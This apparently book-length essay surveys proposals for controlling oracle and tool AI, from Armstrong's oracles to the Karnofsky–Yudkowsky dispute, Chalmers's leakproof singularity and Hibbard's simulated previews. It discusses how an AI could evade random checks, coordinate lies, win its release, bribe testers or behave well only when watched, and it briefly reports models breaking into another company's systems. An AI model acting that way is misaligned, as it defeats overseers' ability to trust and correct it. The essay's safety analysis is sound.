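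This is a more direct way to secure honesty than the other methods, because it removes the motive for slanting an answer instead of trying to detect the slant afterwards. But the honest answer in the example had to be worth something even if nobody read it. The designers need a way to reward accuracy without relying on a human reader, and a precise definition of "reading". In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) later developed the idea into an oracle that earns reward only on the rare occasions when people never see its answer and an automatic system scores it. They also described an oracle that picks from a short list of answers people believe to be safe.

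Automatic scoring works for questions whose answers will later become known, such as a company's profit next year. It can't score whether an AI design is friendly unless people build the design and wait, or already have a reliable test of friendliness like the one Christiano had assumed. Indifference could therefore make an oracle's forecasts more trustworthy without doing the same for its AI designs.

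### Random checks

People can test an oracle's answers even if they are unsure of its goals. Armstrong proposed asking it only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, then choosing some of its answers at random and checking them exhaustively. The choice has to come after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that can work out which questions are tests may lie on the others.

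Armstrong thought that a thousand checked answers would give a pretty good estimate of an oracle's trustworthiness, however many questions people had asked. Statistics supports this, because if a fraction *p* of all the answers are wrong, the probability that a thousand randomly chosen ones are all right is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. A team that finds no errors in its thousand can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the answers are wrong. This limit is nearly the same whether the oracle has answered fifty thousand questions or fifty million.

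An oracle with an error rate below 0.3 per cent would be excellent for many purposes, and more reliable than most human advisers. But that rate still allows up to 3,000 wrong answers in a million, and a dishonest oracle needs only one lie if the lie is important enough. If it told one lie in a million answers, a random check of a thousand would have a 0.1 per cent chance of including it.

A design for a successor is such an answer, because people would ask for it only once or a few times and the outcome would depend on it. A thousand good earlier answers would be weak evidence that the design is good, because they answered a different kind of question. An oracle that wanted to mislead people about the successor would have a strong reason to answer routine questions well.

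The team could try to get around this by dividing the design into parts. If it has 10,000 steps, the oracle has put a flaw into one of them, and the team checks a random 1,000, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw. To be confident in the design, they would have to check nearly all of it, so sampling would save them little work. They also have to be able to recognise a flaw. Armstrong's condition that people could solve the questions themselves means that random checks can make research faster but can't take it beyond what people could eventually understand.

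This would still be very valuable to a team that could design a friendly AI in fifty years but has only five, though it would be of no use to a team that could not design one at all.

Armstrong expected random checks to influence the oracle's behaviour as well, since it would risk discovery every time it lied. How well this works depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the chance that people catch a given lie, *G* what the oracle gains if they don't and *L* what it loses if they do. Lying is unattractive if *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*G*. If people catch one lie in a thousand, the loss has to be more than 999 times the gain. That may hold for a lie about next month's weather, but if a lie could get the oracle a successor that shared its goals, that might be worth more to it than anything people could take away.

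He was less impressed by what he called honey-pots, which are things an oracle might want, such as extra computing power, left within its reach with orders not to touch them. He thought they were important for catching betrayal early in an oracle's development but nearly useless later. He compared them to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which is a worthwhile test only as long as Adam and Eve are dumb. A superintelligence would avoid such an obvious trap.

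### Several oracles

The last check is to build several slightly different oracles, keep them from communicating and ask them all the same question. If one lies, the others will contradict it unless they tell the same lie. Armstrong thought that oracles with different motives would be unlikely to settle on the same lie, particularly if none of them knew what the others wanted, and so might have to tell the truth. This was one of the few cases in which he saw a real use for restricting the information an oracle receives.

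The truth has an advantage here because each oracle can expect an honest one to give it. *Thinking inside the box* cites *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which the economist Thomas Schelling examined how people who cannot communicate coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. The correct answer may stand out in this way to oracles that have nothing else in common.

This depends on the type of question, however. Suppose a question has one true answer and *m* equally tempting false ones. If three oracles each pick a false answer at random, the chance that all three agree is 1/*m*². With a hundred false answers, that is one in ten thousand. But a yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so oracles that lie will all tell the same lie. Agreement is therefore most informative for questions with many possible answers, whereas limits on output favour questions with few, so a project cannot get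 the full benefit of both.

Comparing the answers of several oracles also helps little with designs for a friendly AI, because such a request presumably has many good answers. Three honest oracles would probably send three different designs, so disagreement would not reveal a liar. Christiano had handled a similar difficulty with proofs by narrowing the acceptable ones down to one, but he could do so only because he had a filter that recognised a valid proof.

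It would make more sense to give one oracle's design to the others and ask them what is wrong with it. A flaw is specific, so people may be able to confirm it once an oracle points it out. If no oracle reports one, people learn less, because the design may be good or each oracle may have decided that it has nothing to gain by objecting.

Armstrong concluded that the checks in this group were probably too uncertain to rely on. Random checking seems more reliable than that for routine questions, where the mathematics supports it, but his conclusion is right for the question that the oracle plan most needs answered.

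### Is a safe oracle easier to build than a safe agent?

Armstrong's case for building an oracle, even if every method of controlling it has such gaps, was that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own, because people with opposed values would all describe the same safe oracle. In the companion paper, he wrote that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi matters for a safe general AI but not for a safe oracle.

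He also presented the argument on LessWrong as an imaginary televised debate between two men. When the moderator asks what they would want an autonomous superintelligence to do, each begins a seemingly endless list of demands. When the moderator asks what they would want from an oracle, they reply in unison that it should stay inside the box and answer questions accurately. Readers were not persuaded. One objection was that the two men would disagree again as soon as they asked the oracle for a friendly AI, and several others went further.

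One reader replied that "stay inside the box and answer questions accurately" was about as specific as "obey my commands", and that Hitler and Gandhi could both have said that in answer to the moderator's first question. Agreement on a short sentence therefore does not show that the thing it describes is easy to build safely. Armstrong accepted that "obey my commands" defines a genie, and that a genie is about as hard to build as an oracle. But he thought a safe genie would have to follow the intentions behind a command, even in unusual cases, and would therefore have to be friendly. He did not think the same was true of a safe oracle, though he called this a judgement call.

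His distinction is reasonable for questions about facts. An oracle can say how far away the Moon is without knowing why somebody wants to know. The distinction is less convincing for questions about what to do. In one reader's example, a manufacturer asks how to make paperclips, and the oracle shows him the design for a paperclip maximiser. He then asks how to make them in a way he would be willing to use, and it shows him a paperclip maximiser that looks innocuous. The reader concluded that anyone who could get an oracle to answer such questions properly would have largely solved Friendly AI. To give the manufacturer a useful answer, the oracle has to follow his intentions just as a genie would.

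Others concentrated on the word "accurately". A reader imagined asking how to reduce future human deaths the most and receiving a genetic sequence to insert into one's DNA. The answer might be perfectly accurate if the sequence caused infertility, since fewer births would mean fewer people to die. Armstrong agreed that accuracy was a challenge, and said he really wanted the oracle to be informative and mostly accurate.

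A defender of oracles suggested that people could simply ask what would happen if they followed the advice, and would get into the habit of doing so. The reply was that nobody could answer "What would be the consequences?" exhaustively. The oracle would have to select the consequences that matter to people, so it would need to know what they value. This objection does not quite show that the oracle would have to be friendly, since it could know people's values without sharing them. But it does mean that the oracle's builders cannot leave human values out of it, although the argument from Hitler and Gandhi assumes they can. They need an oracle that understands those values and reports honestly on anything that affects them.

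Commenters also disagreed about whose safety the argument concerned. One pointed out that people would certainly want Hitler's oracle to refuse some of his questions. Somebody replied that people would want other people's oracles to refuse certain questions but would all want much the same from their own. On this view, people agree about how an oracle should treat its owner, which is a narrower kind of safety than most people have in mind. Even so, another commenter noted that everyone would want a copy of a safe oracle but would want to change the values of an autonomous AI, so rival groups could at least work together on making oracles safe.

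#### What "easier" means

At his strongest, Armstrong says that a safe oracle is "strictly" easier than a safe autonomous AI. A simple argument suggests that it is no harder, since anyone who has a safe agent can turn it into a safe oracle by telling it to do nothing except answer questions. The claim that it is strictly easier also requires that someone could have a safe oracle without being able to build a safe agent.

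*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concedes that people who could design a friendly oracle could most likely also design a friendly agent, and would then have no need to restrict themselves to an oracle. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2008.

The two claims are compatible if "safe" and "friendly" mean different things. People can trust a friendly oracle because of its goals. An oracle might instead be safe because it has limited communication with the world, keeps no memory between questions and can predict that people will check some of its answers. These measures are mostly unavailable for an agent, which has to act in the world to be useful. Armstrong's case is sound if it means that people have more ways to keep an oracle safe than to keep an agent safe.

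But those tools protect people best when the oracle answers small questions, and the oracle plan requires them to keep working while the oracle delivers the design of a superintelligence. To get that design, the team has to widen the channel, give the oracle back its earlier results and accept an answer that random checks do not cover. Each of these steps makes the team more dependent on the oracle's motives and brings it closer to needing a friendly oracle, which Armstrong thought would make the plan unnecessary. The 2012 analysis probably best supports a middle option, in which the team uses a tightly restricted oracle for interim results.

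### How the authors judged oracles

*Thinking inside the box* concludes that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. In the companion paper, Armstrong called the search for ways to control an oracle "a generally discouraging exercise". He wanted every project to use the physical methods of control but considered them insufficient, and he found some of the other methods problematic or even dangerous.

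Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom attributed the failures of the proposed AI control methods to a lack of research. Control methods in other fields had gone through long practical refinement or extensive theoretical study, but almost nobody had worked on these. They therefore expected that modest effort could bring a lot of progress. They also thought the failures were useful as a list of approaches to avoid, which might discourage careless optimism and slow down research heading in a dangerous direction.

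Armstrong then went further than the article's abstract, writing that there were strong grounds to direct research on highly intelligent AI towards oracles, since containment and accuracy were simpler than the general problem and people had more tools for them. This recommendation relies a good deal on combining methods. If five methods each fail in 30 per cent of cases and their failures are independent, all five fail together in about 0.24 per cent of cases (0.3⁵). But an oracle that is clever enough to defeat one method is more likely to defeat the rest. If the same oracles defeat all five, the combined failure rate stays at 30 per cent. Nobody knew where between these figures the actual rate lay, though physical walls probably fail for different reasons than rules or training do.

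The recommendation also compares an oracle with an unrestricted AI. Someone who carries out the oracle plan ends up with both, first the oracle and then the agent it helps to design, and a safe oracle does not automatically make that agent safe. Armstrong also noted that an oracle's owners could use it selfishly or destructively.

On LessWrong, Armstrong defended accepting these risks after a reader told him that an oracle should be a last resort, and that researchers should first find out how likely they were to solve Friendly AI directly. Armstrong answered that he would agree if there were infinite time. He felt that people had little chance of solving Friendly AI before somebody built a dangerous system, and thought that building a safe oracle first to help with the design would improve their chances. He added that people are much better at correcting errors than at preventing them, so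 an oracle that makes predictions would suit their strengths.

This is a good argument for using an oracle to check people's plans for errors, because they can change a plan after each prediction, before acting on it. It is a weaker argument for building a design that the oracle has produced. Once people switch on a superintelligent agent, they may be unable to correct errors, so they would still have to prevent them beforehand.

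## The 2012 dispute over tool AI

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that an oracle would have goals of its own, and looked for ways to restrain or shape them. Holden Karnofsky questioned this assumption in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the post explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. His second objection was that the institute neglected the difference between an agent, which acts, and a tool, which computes options, displays them and leaves every action to the user. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that the institute had not answered this objection in clear writing.

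### Calculating without acting

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a tool. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick the driver, because nothing in it works towards making them take a particular route.

He described a tool as a program with two steps:

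1. Calculate which action *A* would maximise a parameter *P*, based on an existing set of data *D*.
2. Summarise this calculation for the user, including what *A* is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would also score well.

An agent has the same first step, but its second step is to carry out *A*. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to display. For instance, IBM's Watson gave its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its best candidates with their scores.

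Karnofsky thought a tool was different from the two kinds of oracle he had come across. One was an unfriendly AI in a box, which people hope to control by force. The other was an AI with a utility function that makes it want to answer helpfully, which he thought was probably as hard to design as a Friendly AI. A tool has no wants, so although it may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, it has no motive to deceive anyone about the ranking. If Karnofsky was right, a tool would meet the honesty premise without a solution to the problem of motives, and would hardly need a box.

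Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that even answering questions requires goals was vague, because it did not explain why ordinary software works without them. In his view, a tool that needs more data can display a recommendation to collect it, with reasons, and wait. He also thought that people could use a tool in a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and produces a new tool.

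### Using a tool to build a safe agent

Karnofsky said explicitly that a tool could help people build a Friendly AI, but he gave the idea only a few sentences. He thought it could help them think through the problem so much better that all earlier work on Friendliness would become irrelevant. It would let people inspect its reasoning and safely test any utility function before putting it into an agent. He hoped for "experiment-informed progress toward a safe 'agent'", but he did not propose asking the tool for a finished design or explain how people would judge one.

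The tests mattered to him because he distrusted theory on its own. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for a Friendly AI. He wrote that complex plans usually fail when people get no feedback along the way.

A tool could provide some of that feedback. Suppose a team enters "the number of smiling faces" as *P*, and the tool's best plan is to cover the Earth with microscopic smileys. The team learns, without anyone getting hurt, that this would be a terrible goal for an agent. The test works because anyone can see what is wrong with the plan.

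Karnofsky had already discussed such a machine in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, first by telephone and then in about six weeks of emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). Karnofsky still called his machine a form of oracle at that time, and he sketched it as a short program. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, uses a fixed set of data to predict the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the best outcome.

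In these emails he predicted that a team with a powerful AI, or several narrower ones, could work on the institute's questions and very quickly make more progress than it had. A "philosopher AI" that could only do philosophy might be enough. He was arguing against funding the research in 2011, not proposing to build an agent. He expected a greedy owner to use the machine to take control of the world. He also doubted that anyone could ever be confident enough in the friendliness of an AI that had rewritten itself beyond recognition.

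Tallinn was most worried about the part of the program that makes predictions. He asked what it would do with a very hard question, such as whether a given program ever halts, and what would guarantee that its efforts to answer had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky replied that prediction is only calculation, and that people also consider actions without performing them.

Tallinn also pointed out that a few lines of code could turn the tool into an agent. In his example, somebody writes a "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends that data. Karnofsky agreed that such an extension would probably be trivial, but he compared it to letting Google Maps drive one's car, which he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to do.

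Tallinn, though, expected that competition might tempt rival groups to cut the time their machines spend waiting for humans. If a tool takes a minute to produce a plan and its owners take a day to study it, the tool is idle more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Karnofsky accepted that this pressure would exist but did not think it mattered much, because the first reckless owner to switch on such a machine would probably win anyway.

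By the end of the exchange, Tallinn had reduced Karnofsky's position to three claims: the first general AI will be a tool of this kind, it will have no side effects, and nobody will use it to create another kind of AI. He put the probability that all three are true below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent. If three independent claims are each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all three are true is about 51 per cent. Karnofsky answered that anyone can make a prediction look unlikely by splitting it into enough parts. Whatever the right figure is, a team that uses a tool to design a safe agent deliberately makes the third claim false.

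### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) treated tool AI as another kind of oracle, a "planning Oracle" that does not modify itself.

He began with the skills the project would need. A tool and an agent look different from outside, but both need a model of the world, and the builders of either must make sure the machine can find the user in that model. He would therefore hire mostly the same people for either project. This is a reasonable defence of his institute, but it does not show that a tool would be dangerous.

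The second point was about safety. Karnofsky's program examines every possible action, which no real machine could do. A plan with 50 steps and ten options at each step has 10⁵⁰ versions, and a computer that checked a billion billion per second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years to check them all. A real planner has to take shortcuts, so its answer depends on which plans its methods can easily produce as well as on what the user wants. Yudkowsky noted that it took people some 30 years of mathematics and programming to solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. To beat human experts at such problems, a planner would have to do original research and write its own programs.

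He thought that displaying the result was just as hard. Someone who asks Deep Blue why it recommends a move can get only a search tree with billions of positions. If a planner gives a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people cannot confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. After taking a dozen answers on faith, they may ask for plans they can understand. The program must then predict how readers will react to different explanations and choose among them on that basis, so it is planning what people will believe.

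Yudkowsky adapted an example from a LessWrong reader, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The machine replies that he will certainly die soon, and the patient, in despair, kills himself. The answer meets the request because the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. A program may also choose a false explanation if it scores explanations by how good their results are instead of how accurate they are. Neither failure requires a wish to deceive, so Karnofsky's observation that a tool has no such wish does not rule them out.

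Third, Yudkowsky denied that tools were such an obvious solution that the institute should already have discussed them. I. J. Good, Vinge and leading AI researchers had not proposed them, and most software does not suggest actions and wait for approval. Computers reallocate memory automatically, and trading programs place orders far faster than a person could approve them. One reader countered that the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins did expect tools. But developers have since built agents as well, including the OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

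Lastly, he argued that full-time specialists should judge such proposals. They would have to work out what people gain when plans go through a human, and he admitted he had made little progress in stating this precisely. He did not think a philosophical AI could easily replace the specialists, and called such an AI FAI-complete, since anyone could ask it which AI to build.

### A plan that nobody can assess

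A tool that designs a successor combines these difficulties. Suppose a team asks for an AI that would cure diseases and leave people in charge. The tool examines ten million designs and scores each from 0 to 100. The best sound design gets 95. The tool's predictions are almost always right, but in one design in a million it misses a disastrous flaw and gives the design 100. About ten of the ten million designs will be of this kind. The chance that there are none is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or about 0.005 per cent, so the tool almost certainly puts a disastrous design at the top of its list.

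Christiano had worried about a hostile mind searching for the rare cases that a test wrongly passes. Here, a search for the highest score finds the same kind of case, even though no hostile mind is involved.

The team now has to find the flaw. If the design has 2,000 modules, people might understand each one and still miss a fault in how two of them interact. Checking all 1,999,000 pairs at ten minutes each would take 50 people working 2,000 hours a year more than three years, and some faults involve three or more modules. The team could give up, or trust the score and build the design. If they build it, the result will be a dangerous agent, even though humans will have approved and carried out every step.

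In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky and two of his regular discussion partners, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript of the meeting, Yudkowsky said that such a machine would not be very safe if people followed its recommendations without really understanding them, which he expected them to do ("and you would").

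He gave an example in which people ask a machine for software to run a laboratory that will help cure malaria. The software works, but it also contains the beginnings of a small AI. The machine doesn't hide this part, but it labels it something like "malaria curing efficiency modulator" and explains it so obscurely that people decide to get on with curing malaria.

Amodei thought they could catch this by asking the machine to predict the future with and without the extra part, since the two predictions would eventually diverge. Yudkowsky agreed that people might notice an error this way, unless someone had stopped the machine from predicting more than a year ahead as a precaution. Amodei's method works well if the machine's predictions are right and only its explanation is poor. It would not help the team with the ten million designs, because in that case the predictions are wrong.

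### Karnofsky's rejoinders

In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky made his proposal more precise. He used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, because its exact definition would make it easier to see where he and Yudkowsky disagreed. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy but have no means of carrying it out. A fixed routine with no goal of its own would print the policy in readable form and answer questions about the policy's effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. They would repeat this many times and automate more only once they had good reason to trust the results.

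Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not do this even in theory. Its goals concern only the signals that reach its sensors, so nobody can ask it to improve anything in the outside world. Its plans are only sequences of output signals, and the models behind them might describe the world in any terms, so a fixed routine would have nothing readable to print.

Like readers who objected to Armstrong's oracles, he also argued that a machine has to know what people value before it can pick out the consequences that matter. In his example, a program does not report that its plan to free up computer storage would overwrite everyone's music.

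Karnofsky said he was not recommending AIXI, and that programmers regularly overcome problems like these. He gave the example of Google Maps, which does not think the way he does and whose raw calculations would mean nothing to him, but whose map lets him understand and judge a route. He thought developers had consistently found it faster and safer to build programs with readable displays, test them and improve them than to prove in advance that they would work. He asked why general AI should be different.

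Yudkowsky thought that Google Maps was far too simple to be a useful comparison. He pointed to the program that won a million-dollar prize from Netflix for predicting which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a particular film. He planned to keep parts of his own AI understandable, but guessed that this might account for 30 per cent of the total difficulty and might be where his plans failed. Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix programmers had good ways to see why their program made its recommendations. He asked for detailed examples of software where testing had failed and proof in advance had been necessary.

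One reader gave cryptography and the space shuttle's navigation software as examples. Cryptography also supports part of Karnofsky's case. Another reader noted that a scheme with a thoroughly checked proof can still fail, for example if an attacker works out the key from how long the computer takes. The readers' examples suggest that people need both proofs and tests, but tests are most useful when a failure is small enough to learn from, such as a bad route that delays a driver by half an hour. A team can test a successor's design on the tool as often as it likes, but those tests rely on the tool's predictions, and the team may have no independent test until it switches the successor on.

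### An engine that "pours out a Friendly AI"

At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky also discussed the hope of getting a Friendly AI from a machine that is not one. He was explaining why he did not expect to hand safety results to a future AI project that had ignored safety until then. He could imagine a technique by which any powerful AI, however it was built, "pours out a Friendly AI", but he did not know what that technique would be. He thought it was possible but too optimistic to count on.

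His other remarks in the same conversation indicate what he thought it would depend on. He did not mind where a proof came from, as long as the source was not a hostile superintelligence that could break out and destroy the rest of the system. He was also fairly relaxed about parts that only form beliefs, because a machine with badly wrong beliefs makes wrong predictions and stops working well, while nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal.

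He was much more worried about a system that changes itself by trying variations and keeping those that have worked. He said people might learn to get useful output from such a "horrible construct" with another 50 years of research. He thought builders who start with a sound overall design can safely use many kinds of components inside it, but probably cannot add the design to a powerful system afterwards.

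Yudkowsky did not think an oracle without goals was impossible either, but he estimated that it would take 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. If he was right, the oracle would arrive too late to help with the problem it was meant to solve. He expected people to build advanced AI with the AI's own help, and did not see how a system without goals could help design itself. Amodei and Steinhardt replied that programmers already get help from compilers and proof assistants, which have no goals.

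Karnofsky agreed that people would have to solve the philosophical problems, but he wanted to wait for better tools. He thought researchers should study the problems when they could "poke" an actual AI, rather than through the pure theory of 2013. Both men's views depended heavily on whether people could see what a powerful AI was doing. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. He was not hopeful, because AI developers usually looked for methods that worked and tried to understand them afterwards.

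### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues returned to the idea of a powerful AI that does not act. Their "Scientist AI" would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with a second system that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. Karnofsky's tool looks for the action with the highest score, whereas a Scientist AI would mainly estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

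Bengio and colleagues proposed using it for scientific research and as a guardrail that blocks other AI systems' actions when those actions are too likely to cause harm. They also wanted it to help researchers work out how to build more capable AI safely, a task they considered too dangerous to give to an agent. This last use is close to the four-step plan, and they stated it more explicitly than Karnofsky had. The paper sets out a research programme, not a finished system.

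Tracking uncertainty would help with a design like the one at the top of the tool's list. Suppose a Scientist AI has ten equally likely theories of how the successor would behave. Nine imply no risk of disaster and one implies a risk of 50 per cent. It would report an overall risk of 5 per cent, and a team that accepts no more than 0.1 per cent would reject the design, even though the most likely prediction is that nothing will go wrong. But this works only if at least one of the theories includes the flaw. Somebody also has to define "disaster" for the machine, which requires saying what people value.

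## Simulated worlds and staged designs

Between 2010 and 2014, three writers worked out routes to a Friendly AI that did not rely on asking a boxed oracle for a finished design. The alternatives were to grow an AI in a simulated world and watch what it does, to preview the future that a proposed design would aim for, and to build a chain of limited AIs that help to prove their successors safe.

### Growing an AI in a simulated world

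In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) described an ideal he called the leakproof singularity. People would create AI in a virtual world whose laws let nothing leak out and prevent any action inside from affecting the outside. The AI could act freely there, and generations of AIs might even design better ones until they reached superintelligence. People would study the result and then decide whether to let it out.

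He had introduced the idea in a 2009 talk. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he expected simulated evolution to be the most promising way to extend machine intelligence. Evolution needs an environment, so the simulated world would both produce the AI and confine it.

Nobody has to ask the AI in Chalmers's simulated world anything, and ideally it does not know that people exist. Chalmers thought an AI that only answers questions might be a useful first step towards less limited ones, but he said little more about it because he expected people to build AIs with goals of their own sooner or later.

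He then argued that the leakproof ideal is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI that has no effect on people is of no use to them, so they must at least observe it. But observation carries information out of the simulated world, and that information affects the observers, who can release the AI if they choose. If the AI can talk to them, it could argue for its release, as Yudkowsky did in the AI-box games. Even if it cannot, it could work out their psychology from human texts it has read and do whatever would make an observer want to let it out. A peaceful, generous simulated society could make observers trust the AI that ran it, even if the AI behaved well only while people were testing it.

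People therefore also have to stop information from leaking in. They should not talk to the AI or give it anything to read about them. Even then, the design of its world contains hints about the designers. Chalmers imagined an "unintelligent design" movement among the simulated beings, who would look for flaws that reveal their creators' weaknesses. He concluded that a superintelligence that wants to leave a virtual world almost certainly will.

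This is a good argument against a perfect seal, but the danger also depends on how much information gets out. In Christiano's encrypted scheme of the same year, people learn a single bit about a successor that fails the test. In a later reply to his commentators, Chalmers said the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody observes. He suggested that superintelligent beings might leave millions of simulations running unobserved and only gather statistics at the end. Human researchers could do something similar, but a few statistics would tell them much less about whether an AI is safe to release than watching the simulation would.

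Keeping information out of the simulated world also makes the AI less useful for designing a friendly successor, because it would not learn what the successor should protect. Its kindness to other simulated creatures is only weak evidence of how it would treat people.

Chalmers still thought that people should develop early AIs in virtual worlds, because this was almost certainly safer than giving them physical bodies. To save computing power, programmers could simulate a simple physical world and run the AIs' minds separately, as many existing virtual worlds do. An AI that examined its simulated body would then find no brain in it, and he expected it to conclude that mind and matter are separate substances. It would also have trouble improving itself, because it could not access its own code. He saw some advantage in this, since people could study the AI without worrying about an intelligence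 explosion.

If they disliked what they saw, they could leave the AI in isolation. Switching it off might be unacceptable, since destroying a world of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide, but they could slow its clock. If they liked what they saw, they could allow limited communication, and later give the AI access to the physical world and to its own code.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2012 that learning how an oracle would handle social questions would require a realistic simulation of society. If people could build one, they might understand society well enough to do without the oracle. The three made an exception for purely technical questions. A simulation for testing bridge designs, for example, needs to model wind and steel but not society. The exception could cover much of the mathematics behind a Friendly AI, but not the question of what the AI should value.

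In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) replied to Chalmers with a formal account of the confinement problem and a protocol for a more secure environment. Yampolskiy held that people should never release the AI, even if they have reason to think it benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because he thought somebody would probably produce an unconfined AI eventually and it would be better if the first one was benign.

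### Previewing what a design would do

In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), Bill Hibbard proposed a system that lets designers look for dangers in an AI before they build it. People would write the design themselves, and the system would show them the future that an AI of that design would try to bring about.

One part of the system is a learner, which observes people and physical objects for a fixed period and then reports a model of the world. It considers every program *q* that might have produced its record of observations *h*, and picks the one with the highest value of

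P(*h* | *q*) × 4^(−|*q*|),

where P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the program would produce the record and |*q*| is the program's length in bits. The second factor favours short programs. There are 2ⁿ programs of *n* bits, so together they get a weight of 2ⁿ × 4⁻ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ, and the weights for all lengths add up to no more than 1, as probabilities must.

Suppose the record is 1, 0, 1. A program that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 would give this record with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a program that tosses a fair coin would give it with probability 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its weight is four times as large, so the learner chooses it. After a hundred observations, eighty of them 1s, the biased program gives the record a probability more than 200 million times as high as the coin program does. The learner would then choose the biased program even if it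 were 13 bits longer than the coin program.

The other part of the system runs a proposed AI inside this model. The designers give the AI a utility function and choose how much less it values later results than earlier ones. At each step, the AI takes the action that the model predicts will lead to the most utility, and the model returns an observation sampled from its own probabilities. Each simulation runs until a fixed end time, and the system repeats it to produce a sample of possible futures.

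Designers then explore these futures on a display that Hibbard compared to Google Earth and Vis5D, a program he had helped write for exploring weather simulations. They can zoom in on a place, move through time and view several runs side by side. The system can also calculate statistics, such as people's future health and wealth.

These futures show what the AI expects to achieve, so they can expose a bad goal even if the details are wrong. Hibbard did not claim that they would be accurate forecasts. They are less useful for finding mistakes in the AI's model of the world, because the simulation uses the same model. If that model misses a side effect of a new technology, the AI will not predict it and the display will not show it.

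Armstrong and his co-authors' objection to simulated societies has less force here, because Hibbard wanted the simulation for its own sake and the learner was supposed to build it. But the learner would have to predict how people would respond to a superintelligence from data recorded before one existed.

#### Why the system should not act on its own

Hibbard stated a theorem that the learner will report its model accurately and will take no unintended actions in pursuit of its task. This is plausible because the learner's formula ranks programs by how well they explain a fixed record and gives no credit for any later state of the world. An AI with a goal might seize more computers to help it reach that goal, but the formula does not reward the learner for doing so.

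The theorem is about the exact formula, which nobody could compute on a realistic record. The search is at least finite. For a record of *n* yes-or-no observations, a program that tosses a fair coin each time has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, which equals 4^(−*n*/2). No program more than *n*/2 bits longer can beat it, so the search can stop there. For one megabyte of observations, the search would still include programs up to four million bits longer than the coin program, and there are more than 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. A real learner would need shortcuts, and Yudkowsky's worry about what a powerful search might find or run along the way would apply to those. Hibbard wrote that it would be useful to find feasible versions of his definitions.

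The learner also has to see how the world responds to an AI's actions, but it cannot safely act itself. Hibbard proposed having many safe, human-level AIs act in its place and talk with people while it watches. He did not explain in this paper how to make those AIs safe, so his system for testing AI designs depends on people already having a safe AI design.

The simulated AI does have a goal, and it might infer from the model that people are testing it in a simulation. If its utility depended on the real world, it would have a reason to manipulate them. Hibbard therefore defined its utility in terms of the simulated world. The AI might still try to bribe the users by putting a message into the simulation, offering to work for them in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favour.

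Hibbard added two safeguards against this. The AI's utility is zero for everything after the end time, and nobody looks at a simulation until it has finished. By the time a user reads the offer, nothing the user does can increase the AI's utility, so the AI has no reason to make the offer. This partially answers Chalmers, since people still observe the AI, but only once it has nothing left to gain. Hibbard did not claim to have settled the matter, and noted, for instance, that simulations running at the same time might influence one another through the users.

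A message could also affect users without being meant for them. An AI may need to persuade people in the simulated world to achieve its goals, and if the simulation is accurate, whatever persuades those simulated people may also persuade the users at the display.

The end time also creates a problem, because an AI with nothing to gain after it will behave differently as that time approaches. Hibbard recommended running the simulation well past the period designers care about. If each day's utility counts for 1 per cent less than the previous day's, everything more than 459 days ahead makes up less than 1 per cent of the total, so designers should disregard roughly the last 15 months of the simulation.

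People, not the system, judge whether a future is good. They choose the goals to test and the statistics to calculate, and they have to notice what is wrong. Average health and wealth might look excellent in a future where nobody is free to disagree with the AI. Hibbard thought the greatest risk in using the system was that its users might be tempted to modify it to act in the real world on their behalf.

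### A chain of provably safe systems

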